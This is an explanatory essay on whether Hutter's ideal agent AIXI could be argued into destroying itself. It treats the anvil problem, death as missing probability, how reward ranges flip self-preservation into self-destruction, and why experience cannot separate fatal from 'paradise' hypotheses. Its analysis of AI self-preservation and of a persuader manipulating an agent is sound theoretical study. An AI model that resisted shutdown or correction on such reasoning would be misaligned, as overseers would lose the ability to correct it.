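# Could a well-trained AIXI be talked into destroying itself?

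## What AIXI is and where the question comes from

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed it in the early 2000s by combining two older theories. Decision theory picks the best action for an agent that already has the right probabilities for what will happen next. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which dates from the 1960s, supplies probabilities when the right ones are unknown. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) calls this a top-down approach because it defines optimal behaviour before considering how to build the machine. No machine can run AIXI, since no finite amount of computation is enough. Theorists find it useful partly because if an agent with unlimited computing power still fails at something, the fault must lie in its definition.

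AIXI's mathematics places the agent outside the world it studies, but any machine that ran something like AIXI would be a physical object that an accident could smash. This is the failing that critics press hardest, and they conclude that such an agent would destroy itself because it would not understand that it was part of the world. Defenders answer that enough experience would make it behave as if it understood. The question here is whether an AIXI with that experience would destroy itself if someone presented it with a persuasive case for doing so.

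### The loop of actions and percepts

AIXI and its environment take turns. At step 1, the agent sends an action $a_1$ and receives a percept, which consists of an observation $o_1$ and a reward $r_1$, and then step 2 begins. In the definition from *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), an action might be a limb movement, an observation might be a camera image, and the reward is a number. A human could supply the rewards by watching the agent and pressing a button whenever it does well.

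The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history, and the agent has nothing else to go on. A spoken argument reaches it as a string of observations, through the same channel as a picture of the laboratory wall. Its only aim is the largest possible sum of rewards between now and some final step $m$, the horizon. (Some versions give later rewards less and less weight instead of cutting them off at $m$.)

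### Solomonoff's prior and the choice of an action

In this theory, an environment is a computer program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. AIXI considers every such program and gives each program $q$ a starting weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1024, and each additional bit halves the weight. Together these weights make up the universal prior. The programs have to use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, because otherwise the weights would add up to infinity.

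AIXI learns by Bayes' rule. When a percept arrives, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave the percept, then rescales the weights to get the posterior. If a program printed something else, its weight falls to zero. Solomonoff induction predicts by averaging the forecasts of all the programs, weighted by the current posterior.

The recipe guarantees that if a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the inductor's total surprise never exceeds 1,000 bits, however long the sequence runs. But the guarantee covers only percepts that actually arrive, not what would have followed an action the agent never took. Fatal actions therefore fall outside it, because a living agent has never taken one.

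To choose its action at step $k$, AIXI combines these weights with a search through everything it might do up to the horizon:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The bracket is the total of the rewards still to come in that sequence of actions and percepts. Each remaining $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might arrive at a step, and each $\max$ stands for the agent's best choice at that step, given what has happened by then. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

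As a toy example, suppose that only two environments exist and that the agent can press one of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. The right button gives a reward of either 1 or 0. In environment A, a 3-bit program, it gives 1 a quarter of the time, and in environment B, a 5-bit program, it gives 1 every time. The prior weights of A and B are 1/8 and 1/32, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. If only the next step counts, the right button has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so the agent presses the left one for 0.5.

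With three steps to go, the agent presses right instead. Pressing left throughout yields 1.5, while pressing right first and then whichever button looks better given the result yields an expected 1.54. What the agent learns on the first step is worth more than the 0.1 it gives up. If the right button yields 1, the agent updates its weights. Environment A gave that percept a probability of 0.25 and environment B a probability of 1, so the weights become 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, or one half each after rescaling. The right button is now worth 0.625 on the next step alone, so the agent presses it again.

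### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI is not computable, although every environment it considers is. Working out the posterior would require finding all the programs that print the history, but some programs run forever without printing their next symbol. No general procedure can distinguish these programs from ones that are merely slow. A calculation can therefore approach AIXI's choice without ever confirming that it has reached it.

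No cleverer method could get round this, because no program can compute Solomonoff's predictions. If one could do so for a string of 0s and 1s, a second program could run it and print, at each step, whichever symbol it had rated less likely. The surprise would then be at least one bit at every step, so the total would be infinite. But the second program has a finite length, so by the guarantee above the total must be finite, which is a contradiction.

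So no program on AIXI's list is AIXI, and none can fully simulate a world that contains a second AIXI. Bensinger (2014) observes in *The Problem with AIXI* that two physically identical agents of this type could meet and never fully understand each other.

Hutter also defined a computable relative, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that compute for at most time $t$ per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl admits a program only if it can find a proof that the program never overestimates its reward, and at each step it follows the admitted program with the highest estimate. This takes time on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ per step, and for programs of 1,000 bits the factor $2^l$ alone exceeds $10^{300}$. AIXItl therefore also falls outside the class of programs it considers, more because of its running time than its length. It can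 be written down quite briefly, but it needs vastly longer per step than the limit $t$ it sets for those programs.

It is debatable how much AIXI's absence from its own hypothesis class matters. *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Bensinger and an invented defender named Xia, who argues that mathematicians reason about uncomputable objects all the time and that a brain can think about a galaxy. Xia's argument has force because a short program might describe roughly what an AIXI-like machine does without reproducing it. AIXI therefore can't have a perfect model of itself, but it may still have a useful one.

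Critics have a stronger argument based on the structure of the formula. The program $q$ takes in actions and returns percepts, but it cannot change the sequence of $\max$ operators. Whatever disaster $q$ describes, under the formula the agent still makes its best choice at every step from $k+1$ to $m$. Such an agent is called Cartesian because its model puts its own computation outside the world it predicts. The name alludes to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. Bensinger describes a barrier between the agent's thinking and its hypothesised world, through which only sensory bits and action bits can pass.

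### The anvil

On 15 March 2008, according to the LessWrong wiki, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a comment on the essay "Qualitatively Confused" that AIXI and AIXItl would both eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". His reason, known as the anvil problem, was that neither can conceive of an outside event changing the structure of its own computation.

The toy case explains why curiosity could lead AIXI to destroy itself. If the right-hand button drops an anvil on the agent, the agent may still press it to test an unlikely hypothesis, because it expects two more steps in which to profit from the answer. That calculation is correct for an ordinary button but wrong for the anvil, because the later steps never come. Critics argue that AIXI cannot tell the two cases apart.

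Others soon made the same criticism. The Alignment Forum wiki cites Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) for the complaint that AIXI's formalism ignores how a real machine can be damaged or changed. The forum essay *AIXI and Existential Despair* treats it as common knowledge that a physical approximation of AIXI would probably destroy itself for spare parts and fail to recognise itself in a mirror. The essay presents these failures as mild compared with another, in which the agent comes to doubt that its decisions affect anything and starts to act erratically.

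Bensinger's dialogue of 18 March 2014 is the fullest statement of the case. It calls the anvil problem "immortalism" and lists it with two other symptoms of Cartesianism: the agent cares only about its own reward signal, and it cannot improve its own hardware intelligently. Xia asks what AIXI would expect to experience after the anvil strikes. Bensinger replies that this depends on its past. An agent that has spent its life in a laboratory will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory, while one that has had trouble with grit on its lens may expect a clearer view once the camera is gone.

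Yudkowsky made his remark in a comment thread, and nobody has formally proved it. If AIXI cannot represent the destruction of its own computation, it cannot avoid an action because it would cause that destruction. It might still avoid the action for another reason, such as a long record of rewards falling whenever its body was harmed. Hutter expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice, according to Cole Wyeth, a researcher who has discussed it with him and later proposed a revised definition of AIXI to deal with it. In Wyeth's rough summary of Hutter's view, posted beneath the dialogue, the agent will observe its own actions through its camera and build a model of its hardware from what it sees.

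### From the anvil to the persuader

A commenter remarked that his own children would have maimed or killed themselves long ago without their parents watching over them. Bensinger agreed that data matter too. He wrote that his criticism is very wrong if AIXI starts without a conception of death and eventually arrives at one, and that the key question is whether AIXI "ever grows up into a consistently rational agent".

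The version with a persuader comes from the same comment section. Gunnar Zarncke recalled a news story, without vouching for it, about a fraudster in a cult. The man had talked unhappy people into giving their wealth to another person and then killing themselves, on the promise that they would wake up elsewhere in that person's body. Zarncke wrote that the story would not convince him, and asked whether it could convince AIXI. Another commenter, V_V, thought it could not if AIXI had enough experience of the world, but gave no argument in the comment. A short search of the forum threads found no earlier statement of the question and no published work that tests it, but the search did not cover the preprint archives.

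Zarncke's question changes the anvil problem in two ways. First, Yudkowsky's agent drops the anvil out of curiosity, and a defender can blame inexperience, since a toddler might do the same. That defense doesn't work for an agent with years of percepts, which has seen machines break and heard people make promises they didn't keep. Second, the agent no longer has to come up with a fatal hypothesis by itself, because a persuader supplies one, with reasons, at a time the persuader chooses.

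The argument for self-destruction must also lead AIXI to expect more reward, because reward is all it maximises. Showing that its end would benefit mankind is not enough to give it a motive. V_V pointed out that nobody should want an agent wholly incapable of destroying itself, and gave the example of one that crashes its spaceship into an asteroid to keep the asteroid from hitting the Earth. A well-trained agent should turn the fraudster down but still be able to sacrifice itself in a case like that.

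### Three things that "self-destruction" can mean

The persuader may be asking for any of three things, and AIXI's mathematics handles them very differently.

One is damage to the body, meaning the sensors and actuators. The camera fails, or the arm stops responding to commands, while the computation that chooses the actions keeps running somewhere safe. These failures show up in the percepts, so AIXI can learn about them as it learns about anything else. A commenter on Bensinger's post, itaibn0, imagined an agent that runs on several machines in different places that share data. Whenever someone destroys a machine, the agent finds that it can no longer see or act there, and it can draw conclusions about the remaining machines. Bensinger accepted that losing a robot body is like losing a robot arm, in that it limits what the agent can achieve but leaves its software unharmed. He still expected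 AIXI to be unusually bad at working out for itself that it should keep the robot intact.

Damage to the hardware that computes the choices causes a different problem. If a magnet flips bits in the processor, the camera still works and percepts keep arriving, but the action carried out is no longer the one the formula picks, or the stored history is no longer the true one. The $\max$ operators in the formula don't account for either error. According to Bensinger, even an agent that had a sensor on every cell of its own memory and predicted the readings perfectly would still treat each of its future actions as the outcome of correct reasoning from intact memories.

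The most complete form of destruction is the end of all percepts. After step $k$, AIXI receives nothing, not even a black image or a reward of zero. Bensinger holds that AIXI cannot expect this in any useful sense. Martin, Everitt and Hutter argue in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that it can, because the probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, and one can read the shortfall as its estimate of the probability that it dies.

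A real anvil could cause all three in the same second, but a persuader can admit to only some of them. Zarncke's fraudster admits that the body and the brain will be destroyed, and denies only that the percepts will stop.

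## What death can mean to an agent that only predicts percepts

Zarncke's fraudster succeeds only if AIXI expects its percepts to continue after the anvil lands. If AIXI expected them to stop, its choice would depend on how much it valued that outcome. Bensinger doubts that AIXI would expect this, and his argument rests on the length of programs. Martin and colleagues show that the value of dying depends on the numbers the designers use for rewards.

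### The argument from program length

Bensinger's argument relies on the universal prior giving more weight to shorter programs. He says a machine that can halt as well as print 0 or 1 is more complicated than one that can only print 0 or 1, so a program that halts needs extra bits. A living agent has never seen its percepts stop, so nothing in its history justifies those bits. For any program that prints the history so far and then halts, there is therefore a shorter one that prints the same history and keeps going. Bensinger concludes that AIXI will never strongly expect its percepts to end.

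In the dialogue, Xia proposes a third symbol, 2, to stand for death, and would delete every program that prints anything else after a 2. Bensinger replies that the new label makes no difference, because after a lifetime of 0s and 1s, a program that switches to endless 2s tomorrow is still longer than one that continues with 0s and 1s. Xia also suggests that the horizon already serves as death, because AIXI gives no weight to anything after it. But the programmer fixes the horizon in advance, and an accident can happen long before it.

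Xia's best counterexample is the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4. A Solomonoff inductor given these numbers should assign a high probability to a program that prints 2 and then 0 forever, so the simplest continuation includes a permanent blank that the inductor has never seen. Bensinger answers that, for this kind of agent, the end of a sequence is more like the word PINEAPPLE appearing in a list of numbers than like a fall to 0. Xia says that endless zeros would be enough. Bensinger replies that an agent's life looks nothing like a countdown, since every earlier run of zeros gave way to a 1 and every earlier punishment ended. He asks the reader to imagine a morning of bizarre accidents with a toaster, and then to estimate the probability that the universe will end at the next attempt to make toast.

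The countdown refutes the general claim that simplicity always favours more of the same. The claim could still hold for typical histories, but the toaster is a weak guide to those, because nobody has seen a toaster end anything, whereas an agent may have seen many anvils and many crushed machines.

The premise about halting has a technical flaw as well. A program can stop printing without a halt instruction, because it can enter a loop and compute forever without printing another symbol. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines Solomonoff's prior so that a program counts towards a string if its output begins with that string, whether or not it ever prints more. The paper treats the version that excludes programs with finite output as a separate object. AIXI's hypotheses therefore already include programs that stop printing, so nobody has to add them.

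Bensinger can still say that a program needs extra code to fall silent exactly when the anvil lands. If that code takes ten bits, the program starts with 1/1024 of the weight of a rival that doesn't fall silent, and the ratio stays the same for as long as both predict the percepts equally well. The silent program's probability therefore stays low but above zero. Nobody in the exchange worked out how many bits the silence would take.

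### Is endless nothing as good as death?

An anonymous AIXI specialist who replied to Bensinger's earlier essay on the subject saw no need for silent programs, arguing that there is no real distinction between the end of all percepts and an endless, unchanging percept, such as "black" or "nothing", with a fixed reward. AIXI considers every computable sequence of this kind possible, whether the fixed reward is neutral or the worst there is. On this view, "death" is a somewhat arbitrary label for certain scenarios.

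This reply answers the objection that AIXI cannot represent its death. It is weaker against the objection that AIXI would find death improbable, since a program that prints endless black may still be longer than one that keeps showing the laboratory. It also doesn't specify the fixed reward that comes with the blank, and an endless blank with a reward of 1 per step would be ideal for an agent that cares only about reward.

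One of Bensinger's commenters wrote that he couldn't imagine not existing either. He knew only that he would no longer learn or act after his death, and he thought that was all an AI needed to know. Bensinger objected that a program that halts is closer to a prediction that everything ends than to a model of a world that continues without AIXI. Another commenter disagreed because a program can model a whole universe, including periods when the agent does not exist.

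The disagreement does not affect AIXI's choices, because AIXI gives no value to events after its last percept. It would affect the choices of an agent that cared about the world it left behind, such as V_V's spaceship pilot.

### Missing probability as the chance of death

Martin and colleagues start from the programs that fall silent. Suppose that after a certain action AIXI gives a dark image a probability of 0.6 and a bright image a probability of 0.3, and that no other percept is possible. The remaining 0.1 belongs to programs that print nothing more. Mathematicians call a set of predictions that may add up to less than 1 a semimeasure, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, it is

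$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha),$$

where the sum runs over all possible percepts $e$.

This number can be read as the probability of death because an agent, in the formalism, is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has no input and the agent never acts again. This reading can also represent any schedule of risks (say 1% today and 50% on the edge of a cliff), because some semimeasure has exactly those losses.

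Martin and colleagues then prove that this kind of death is equivalent to a more familiar one. For any environment with some loss, they build a second environment with one extra percept that means "dead". This percept has a reward of 0, appears with a probability equal to the loss, and then repeats forever. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the value is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities, and all the terms that the second environment adds are multiplied by 0.

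The theorem confirms the anonymous specialist's claim only when the reward is 0 at every step. An endless stream of empty percepts then has the same value as death. Death has value 0 because rewards that never arrive add nothing to a sum, not because anyone assigned it that value.

The proof uses a newer definition of value than Hutter's original formula. In the original, the last sum covers only programs that print percepts all the way to the horizon. A program that stops printing them early contributes nothing, not even the rewards it printed before it stopped. Leike and Hutter observe that with an infinite horizon this amounts to conditioning on surviving forever. The newer definition, called recursive, weights each reward by the probability that the agent lives long enough to receive it.

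The two definitions can give a fatal action different values. Suppose two steps remain. One button gives a reward of 1 now and kills the agent on the next step, while another gives 0.4 on each step. Under the recursive definition, the fatal button is worth 1 and the safe one 0.8. Under the original formula, the fatal button is worth 0, so an agent using it would turn down the larger reward. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that an agent using the original formula does not maximise expected reward when some probability is missing.

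Some versions of the theory have no missing probability. The most common correction, Solomonoff normalisation, divides each prediction by the total, so that 0.6 and 0.3 become about 0.67 and 0.33. A normalised AIXI never expects its percepts to stop, which makes it the immortalist that Bensinger described. It can still expect an endless blank with a reward of 0, and by the theorem that expectation would affect its choices in the same way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts, uses both approaches. One of its constructions gives the missing probability to a special token meaning that the universe, and the agent with it, has ceased to exist. In the other, a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle distributes the missing probability among the ordinary outputs.

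### How the range of rewards turns avoidance into seeking

If death is worth exactly 0, whether an agent seeks or avoids it depends on the value of staying alive. Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that already knows the true environment and whose rewards are bounded. If the rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that brings certain and immediate death, provided that some other action is worth more than 0. If the rewards are always negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available.

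A hypothetical agent has ten steps left and three options. It can do safe work for a reward of 0.6 per step. It can gamble, with a one-half chance of dying at once and otherwise a reward of 0.9 per step for all ten steps. Or it can drop the anvil and die for certain. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Safe work then earns −0.4 per step, and a successful gamble earns −0.1 per step.

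| Option | Expected number of percepts | Value with rewards from 0 to 1 | Value with rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe work | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Gamble | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Anvil | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order reverses, although the designers may have thought they were only relabelling the scale. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers an option's value by the number of percepts the agent expects to receive under it, shown in the column of expected percepts. In an environment without death, every option yields ten percepts, so every option loses 10 and the ranking stays the same. Textbooks therefore treat such a shift as harmless, and Leike and Hutter allow it only where the probabilities add up to 1. When the agent can die, the shift subtracts 1 for each step it stays alive, so the options under which it expects to live longest lose the most.

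With rewards on both sides of 0, the agent would prefer death whenever it expected the rest of its life to total less than 0. The choice of reward range therefore affects whether the agent tries to preserve itself. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this choice as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way, before it could improve itself into something dangerous. They add that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard. A persuader wouldn't need to deceive such an agent about the anvil, because an accurate description of what the anvil does would give the agent enough reason to destroy itself.

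These two theorems cover cases where death is certain, but AIXI is never certain that it will die. Whatever it does, some program in its mixture fits the history and keeps outputting percepts, so the loss stays below 1. This part of Bensinger's argument is sound. But AIXI may not need to assign death a high probability to refuse it.

In this example, rewards again range from 0 to 1, ten steps remain, and safe work is worth 6 in total. Even if every surviving program predicted the maximum reward after the anvil, the anvil would be worth at most $(1-L) \times 10$, where $L$ is the loss, the chance AIXI gives to death. AIXI therefore refuses whenever $L$ is above 40%. If safe work earned 0.95 per step, an $L$ above 5% would be enough. If it earned only 0.1 per step, refusal would be guaranteed only when $L$ was above 90%. So if Bensinger is right that AIXI gives death only a low probability,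 badly rewarded agents are the most at risk.

### Why surviving makes AIXI more confident of surviving

Surviving can only lower AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. Suppose the true environment has a 10% chance of killing the agent at each step. The prior also contains a safe version of this environment, which gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills. Each time a percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of the risky environment by 0.9 relative to the safe one.

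If both environments start with equal weight and AIXI considers no others, its first estimate of the risk is 5% per step. After ten steps the risky environment has about 26% of the weight, and the estimate has fallen to 2.6%. After fifty steps the estimate is about 0.05%, while the true risk is still 10%. Only about one agent in 200 lives that long, but any agent that does will have made the same estimate.

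Martin and colleagues prove the general version. On any history, the weight of a risky environment relative to its safe twin never increases, and it falls whenever the agent survives a step that could have killed it. This requires the safe twin to be among the agent's hypotheses, which is a mild condition for AIXI. Under a further theorem, AIXI's estimate of the risk tends to 0 as the history grows, even when the real danger never lessens. That theorem requires the true environment to be computable and the agent to use the universal prior. The limit applies only to actions the agent actually takes, and only on histories that don't end.

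"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" attributes the agent's growing confidence that it will survive to an observation selection effect, since the agent only ever sees histories in which it lived. The updating isn't a mistake, because an outsider who watched a single agent survive fifty steps would also start to think the environment was safe. But the outsider could change his mind if the agent then died, which the agent can't do.

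A cautious agent learns less about danger. Martin and colleagues write that "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." In another example from the same paper, one action is always safe and a second amounts to jumping off a cliff. While the agent takes only the safe action, the environment where jumping is deadly and an otherwise identical one where it is safe predict exactly the same percepts, so their relative weights never change. The agent becomes sure that it will survive if it keeps taking the safe action, but its belief about whether jumping is deadly stays at its prior.

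Two AIXIs of the same age can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to persuade. An AIXI that has survived many real dangers may give little weight to the next one if its best programs treat the dangers as alike. If it has avoided such dangers instead, it keeps whatever fear it began with, though other experience might add to that fear.

### Reading the loss as ignorance

Hutter, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later helped develop an alternative. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) aims to let AIXI pursue goals other than reward by assigning a utility to each possible history. This requires deciding how to treat histories that break off. If a break is read as death, the history before it is a complete life and gets its own utility. Designers can then choose the value of death instead of inheriting the value 0, as long as utilities vary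 continuously (small differences in the distant future must not cause jumps).

They consider it just as natural to read the loss as ignorance. On this view, a program that stops producing output is no longer useful as a predictor, but it hasn't predicted death, and the missing probability might belong to any continuation. Instead of one probability distribution, the agent then has a set of them, one for each way of dividing up the missing probability. In the field of imprecise probability, this is called a credal set.

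Wyeth and Hutter examine the Choquet integral as a way for an agent with a credal set to choose actions. In this setting, the integral gives the expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set. They prove that this equals the ordinary recursive value if there are finitely many possible rewards and the smallest is 0. The worst that can follow a break is then an endless run of zero rewards, which has the same value as death. With the standard reward range of 0 to 1, AIXI behaves the same under either reading.

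The readings give different results when rewards are negative. In the earlier example with rewards from −1 to 0, the pessimistic agent assumes it will receive −1 per step after the anvil, so it values the anvil at −10. By the same rule, it values the gamble at −5.5, and it still values safe work at −4. This restores the ranking from before the designers subtracted 1, so the agent no longer chooses to destroy itself. Shifting the rewards no longer changes the ranking, because the assumed worst case shifts with them.

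The ignorance reading can also make an agent more reckless. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction half the time, before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. Under the death reading, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Under the ignorance reading, the agent assumes that after the interaction ends it will still receive at least 1 per step, the lowest reward in this environment. This adds 2/3 to the value of always choosing action 2, raising it to 4/3, so the agent takes the risk at every step.

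One mathematical advantage of the ignorance reading is that, with suitable non-negative utilities, a computer can approximate the pessimistic value from below. The death reading can lose this property when some rewards are negative. However, Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. An optimistic agent with the same credal set could treat the missing probability as the chance of reaching paradise, which is what Zarncke's fraudster wants.

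### From broken hardware to missing percepts

None of these theorems deals with hardware. When Martin and colleagues prove that an agent avoids the cliff, they assume it knows that jumping ends its percepts. AIXI would have to infer this connection through its programs. The loss is the combined weight of the programs that stop producing percepts, for whatever reason, and an endless loop in a program has no obvious link to an anvil falling on AIXI's hardware. Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death.

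The Cartesian structure of the definition makes the link harder to draw. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him. The player can allow that the game might freeze, and may even suspect that a certain move would freeze it, but he has no reason to conclude that breaking one particular object in the game would make the screen go dark.

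A program that simulates the whole laboratory, including the computer on which AIXI runs, also needs a rule for turning the simulated world into percepts, such as copying the contents of a certain memory register at each step. When the anvil crushes the register, what happens next depends on the rule. If the rule is to search until the register is found, the program searches forever and prints nothing more, which counts as death. If the rule returns a blank when the register is missing, AIXI expects endless zeros. If the rule copies whatever now occupies the same place, it will produce garbage, some of which will read as high rewards. All three versions of the program have predicted every percept so far equally well, because the register has always been intact, and none of the theorems determines which version is the shortest.

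## What experience can and cannot teach about one's own destruction

V_V thought that an AIXI with enough experience of the world would turn the fraudster down. Solomonoff's convergence theorem gives one measure of "enough", because it limits the total error his predictor can make in any computable environment. Like the guarantee on total surprise described earlier, it doesn't cover predictions about actions the agent has never taken.

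### A guarantee for the actions the agent takes

Suppose a computable environment $\mu$ produces a sequence of symbols, and Solomonoff's predictor $M$ gives a probability to each next symbol. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the theorem reads

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{x_t}\big(M(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] < K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1).$$

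The left side adds up, over all time, the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the true ones, averaged over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $\mu$. (*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives half this bound because it counts the gap for only one of two possible symbols.)

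The mixture contains $\mu$ with a starting weight of roughly $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so $M$ gives every sequence at least that fraction of the probability that $\mu$ gives it. $M$'s total surprisal therefore exceeds $\mu$'s by at most about $K(\mu)$ bits. At each step, the squared gap is at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69, times the expected extra surprisal. Summing over the steps proves the bound.

For a 1,000-bit environment, the total is at most about 693, ignoring the constant. A prediction that is wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to it, so on average $M$ makes at most about 69,000 such predictions, however long the sequence runs. At one percept per second, that many predictions would take less than a day. For a million-bit environment, the maximum would take a little over two years. The errors may be spread over a much longer life, because the bound doesn't limit when they occur. A confident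 and completely wrong prediction about the anvil would add at most 2 to the total, so an agent could stay well within the bound and still make one fatal mistake.

The theorem is about a predictor that only watches, whereas AIXI also acts. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) connects the two cases through an imagined outside observer who knows the agent's policy and predicts its whole history, including its actions. Each of the observer's hypotheses combines that policy with a different environment. This is an ordinary prediction problem, so the agent's forecasts about the results of its own behaviour approach the truth. But if the policy never drops the anvil, this result doesn't cover forecasts about dropping it, because the drop is never part of the history the observer predicts.

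*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves the matching result for rewards. If the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, then as the history grows, the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. The agent may still underestimate another policy, therefore never follow it, and so never discover the error. *Exploration Potential* (2016) describes the same limit for a whole class of learning agents, whose models need not converge to the truth even when they correctly predict the value of the agent's own policy.

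A physical machine could only approximate Solomonoff's predictor, and its guarantee would be much weaker even for actions it does take. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider predictors whose average extra surprise, over sequences drawn from the universal mixture, is at most $\eta$ bits. They prove that the total error in an environment $\mu$ can be on the order of $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and the environment takes 20 bits to describe, the total error can be around 10,000, compared with about 14 for the exact predictor. Their construction spoils the predictions that follow one very improbable opening, which hardly affects the average but causes large errors in an environment that always opens that way.

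### Two environments that experience cannot separate

Suppose AIXI works in a laboratory where an anvil hangs above its hardware, and one of its actions releases the anvil. Two of its hypotheses, Fatal and Paradise, give identical probabilities for every percept as long as it leaves the release alone. Once it pulls the release, Fatal predicts a reward of 0 at every later step, and Paradise predicts a reward of 1. As with the cliff described earlier, safe behaviour never changes the ratio of their weights. By Bayes' rule, that ratio after a history $h$ is

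$$\frac{w(F\mid h)}{w(P\mid h)}=\frac{w(F)}{w(P)}\times\prod_{k}\frac{F(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)}{P(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)},$$

where $F$ and $P$ are the two environments, and $a_k$ and $e_k$ are the action and the percept at step $k$. Every factor in the product equals 1 until AIXI pulls the release.

If Paradise takes three more bits to write than Fatal, Fatal keeps 8 times the weight of Paradise. Suppose that experience has eliminated every other hypothesis, that ten steps remain, and that safe work is worth 6 in total, as in the earlier examples. Pulling the release is then worth 10 × 1/9, or about 1.1, and AIXI refuses. If Fatal is instead three bits longer, pulling the release is worth about 8.9, and AIXI pulls it, even though its history may be exactly the same.

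*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs such a pair from any environment in AIXI's class and any computable policy. The second environment behaves exactly like the first as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. AIXI's hypotheses include both environments.

Experience can still help by eliminating other hypotheses. Suppose AIXI starts with a third hypothesis, Harmless, in which anvils bounce off all machines. Harmless is one bit shorter than Fatal, so the starting weights of Harmless, Fatal and Paradise are in the ratio 16 : 8 : 1, and AIXI gives Fatal a probability of 32%. If AIXI then sees an anvil crush a robot across the room, the probability of Harmless drops to zero and that of Fatal rises to 89%. Seeing a thousand more robots crushed would leave Fatal at 89%, because Fatal and Paradise both predict that anvils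 crush other robots.

How well indirect evidence can protect AIXI therefore depends on how many extra bits a program needs to make an exception for AIXI's own hardware. In the comments on Bensinger's dialogue, Cyan, a Bayesian statistician, argued that it needs many, because a program that lets AIXI go on having experiences after it smashes itself has to treat one chunk of the universe differently from everything else. The commenter itaibn0 answered that every program to which AIXI gives substantial weight must already treat that chunk as special, because AIXI's percepts come from it. Cyan agreed, but said that AIXI could learn from experience that the chunk is special in this way, and that this was consistent with a world in which AIXI could die.

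itaibn0's reply has some force because a program that has already specified the location of AIXI's hardware needs few extra bits to refer to it again. But the program must also specify what happens there after the anvil falls. If the exception took ten extra bits in total, AIXI would assign Paradise a probability of about one in a thousand, and the fraudster would have little to exploit. No one in the thread estimated how many bits it would take.

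### Near-misses, broken motors and books

If an anvil lands a metre away, AIXI's camera shakes. If it lands on an arm, the arm stops working and AIXI may receive less reward. From a series of such accidents, AIXI can infer that the damage grows as the anvil lands closer. Xia relies on this kind of generalisation in the dialogue when she says that a Solomonoff inductor shown eight deadly things that hurt as they approach would predict the ninth. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn what its programmers think is deadly, not what actually is. That objection applies to punishments that people hand out, but not to an anvil that breaks an arm. He also objects that some dangers give no warning until it is too late, which does apply here. AIXI also survives each near-miss, which adds to the rising confidence described earlier. Accidents at many distances would help most, because a program that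 fits them all with one rule can extend the rule to a direct hit.

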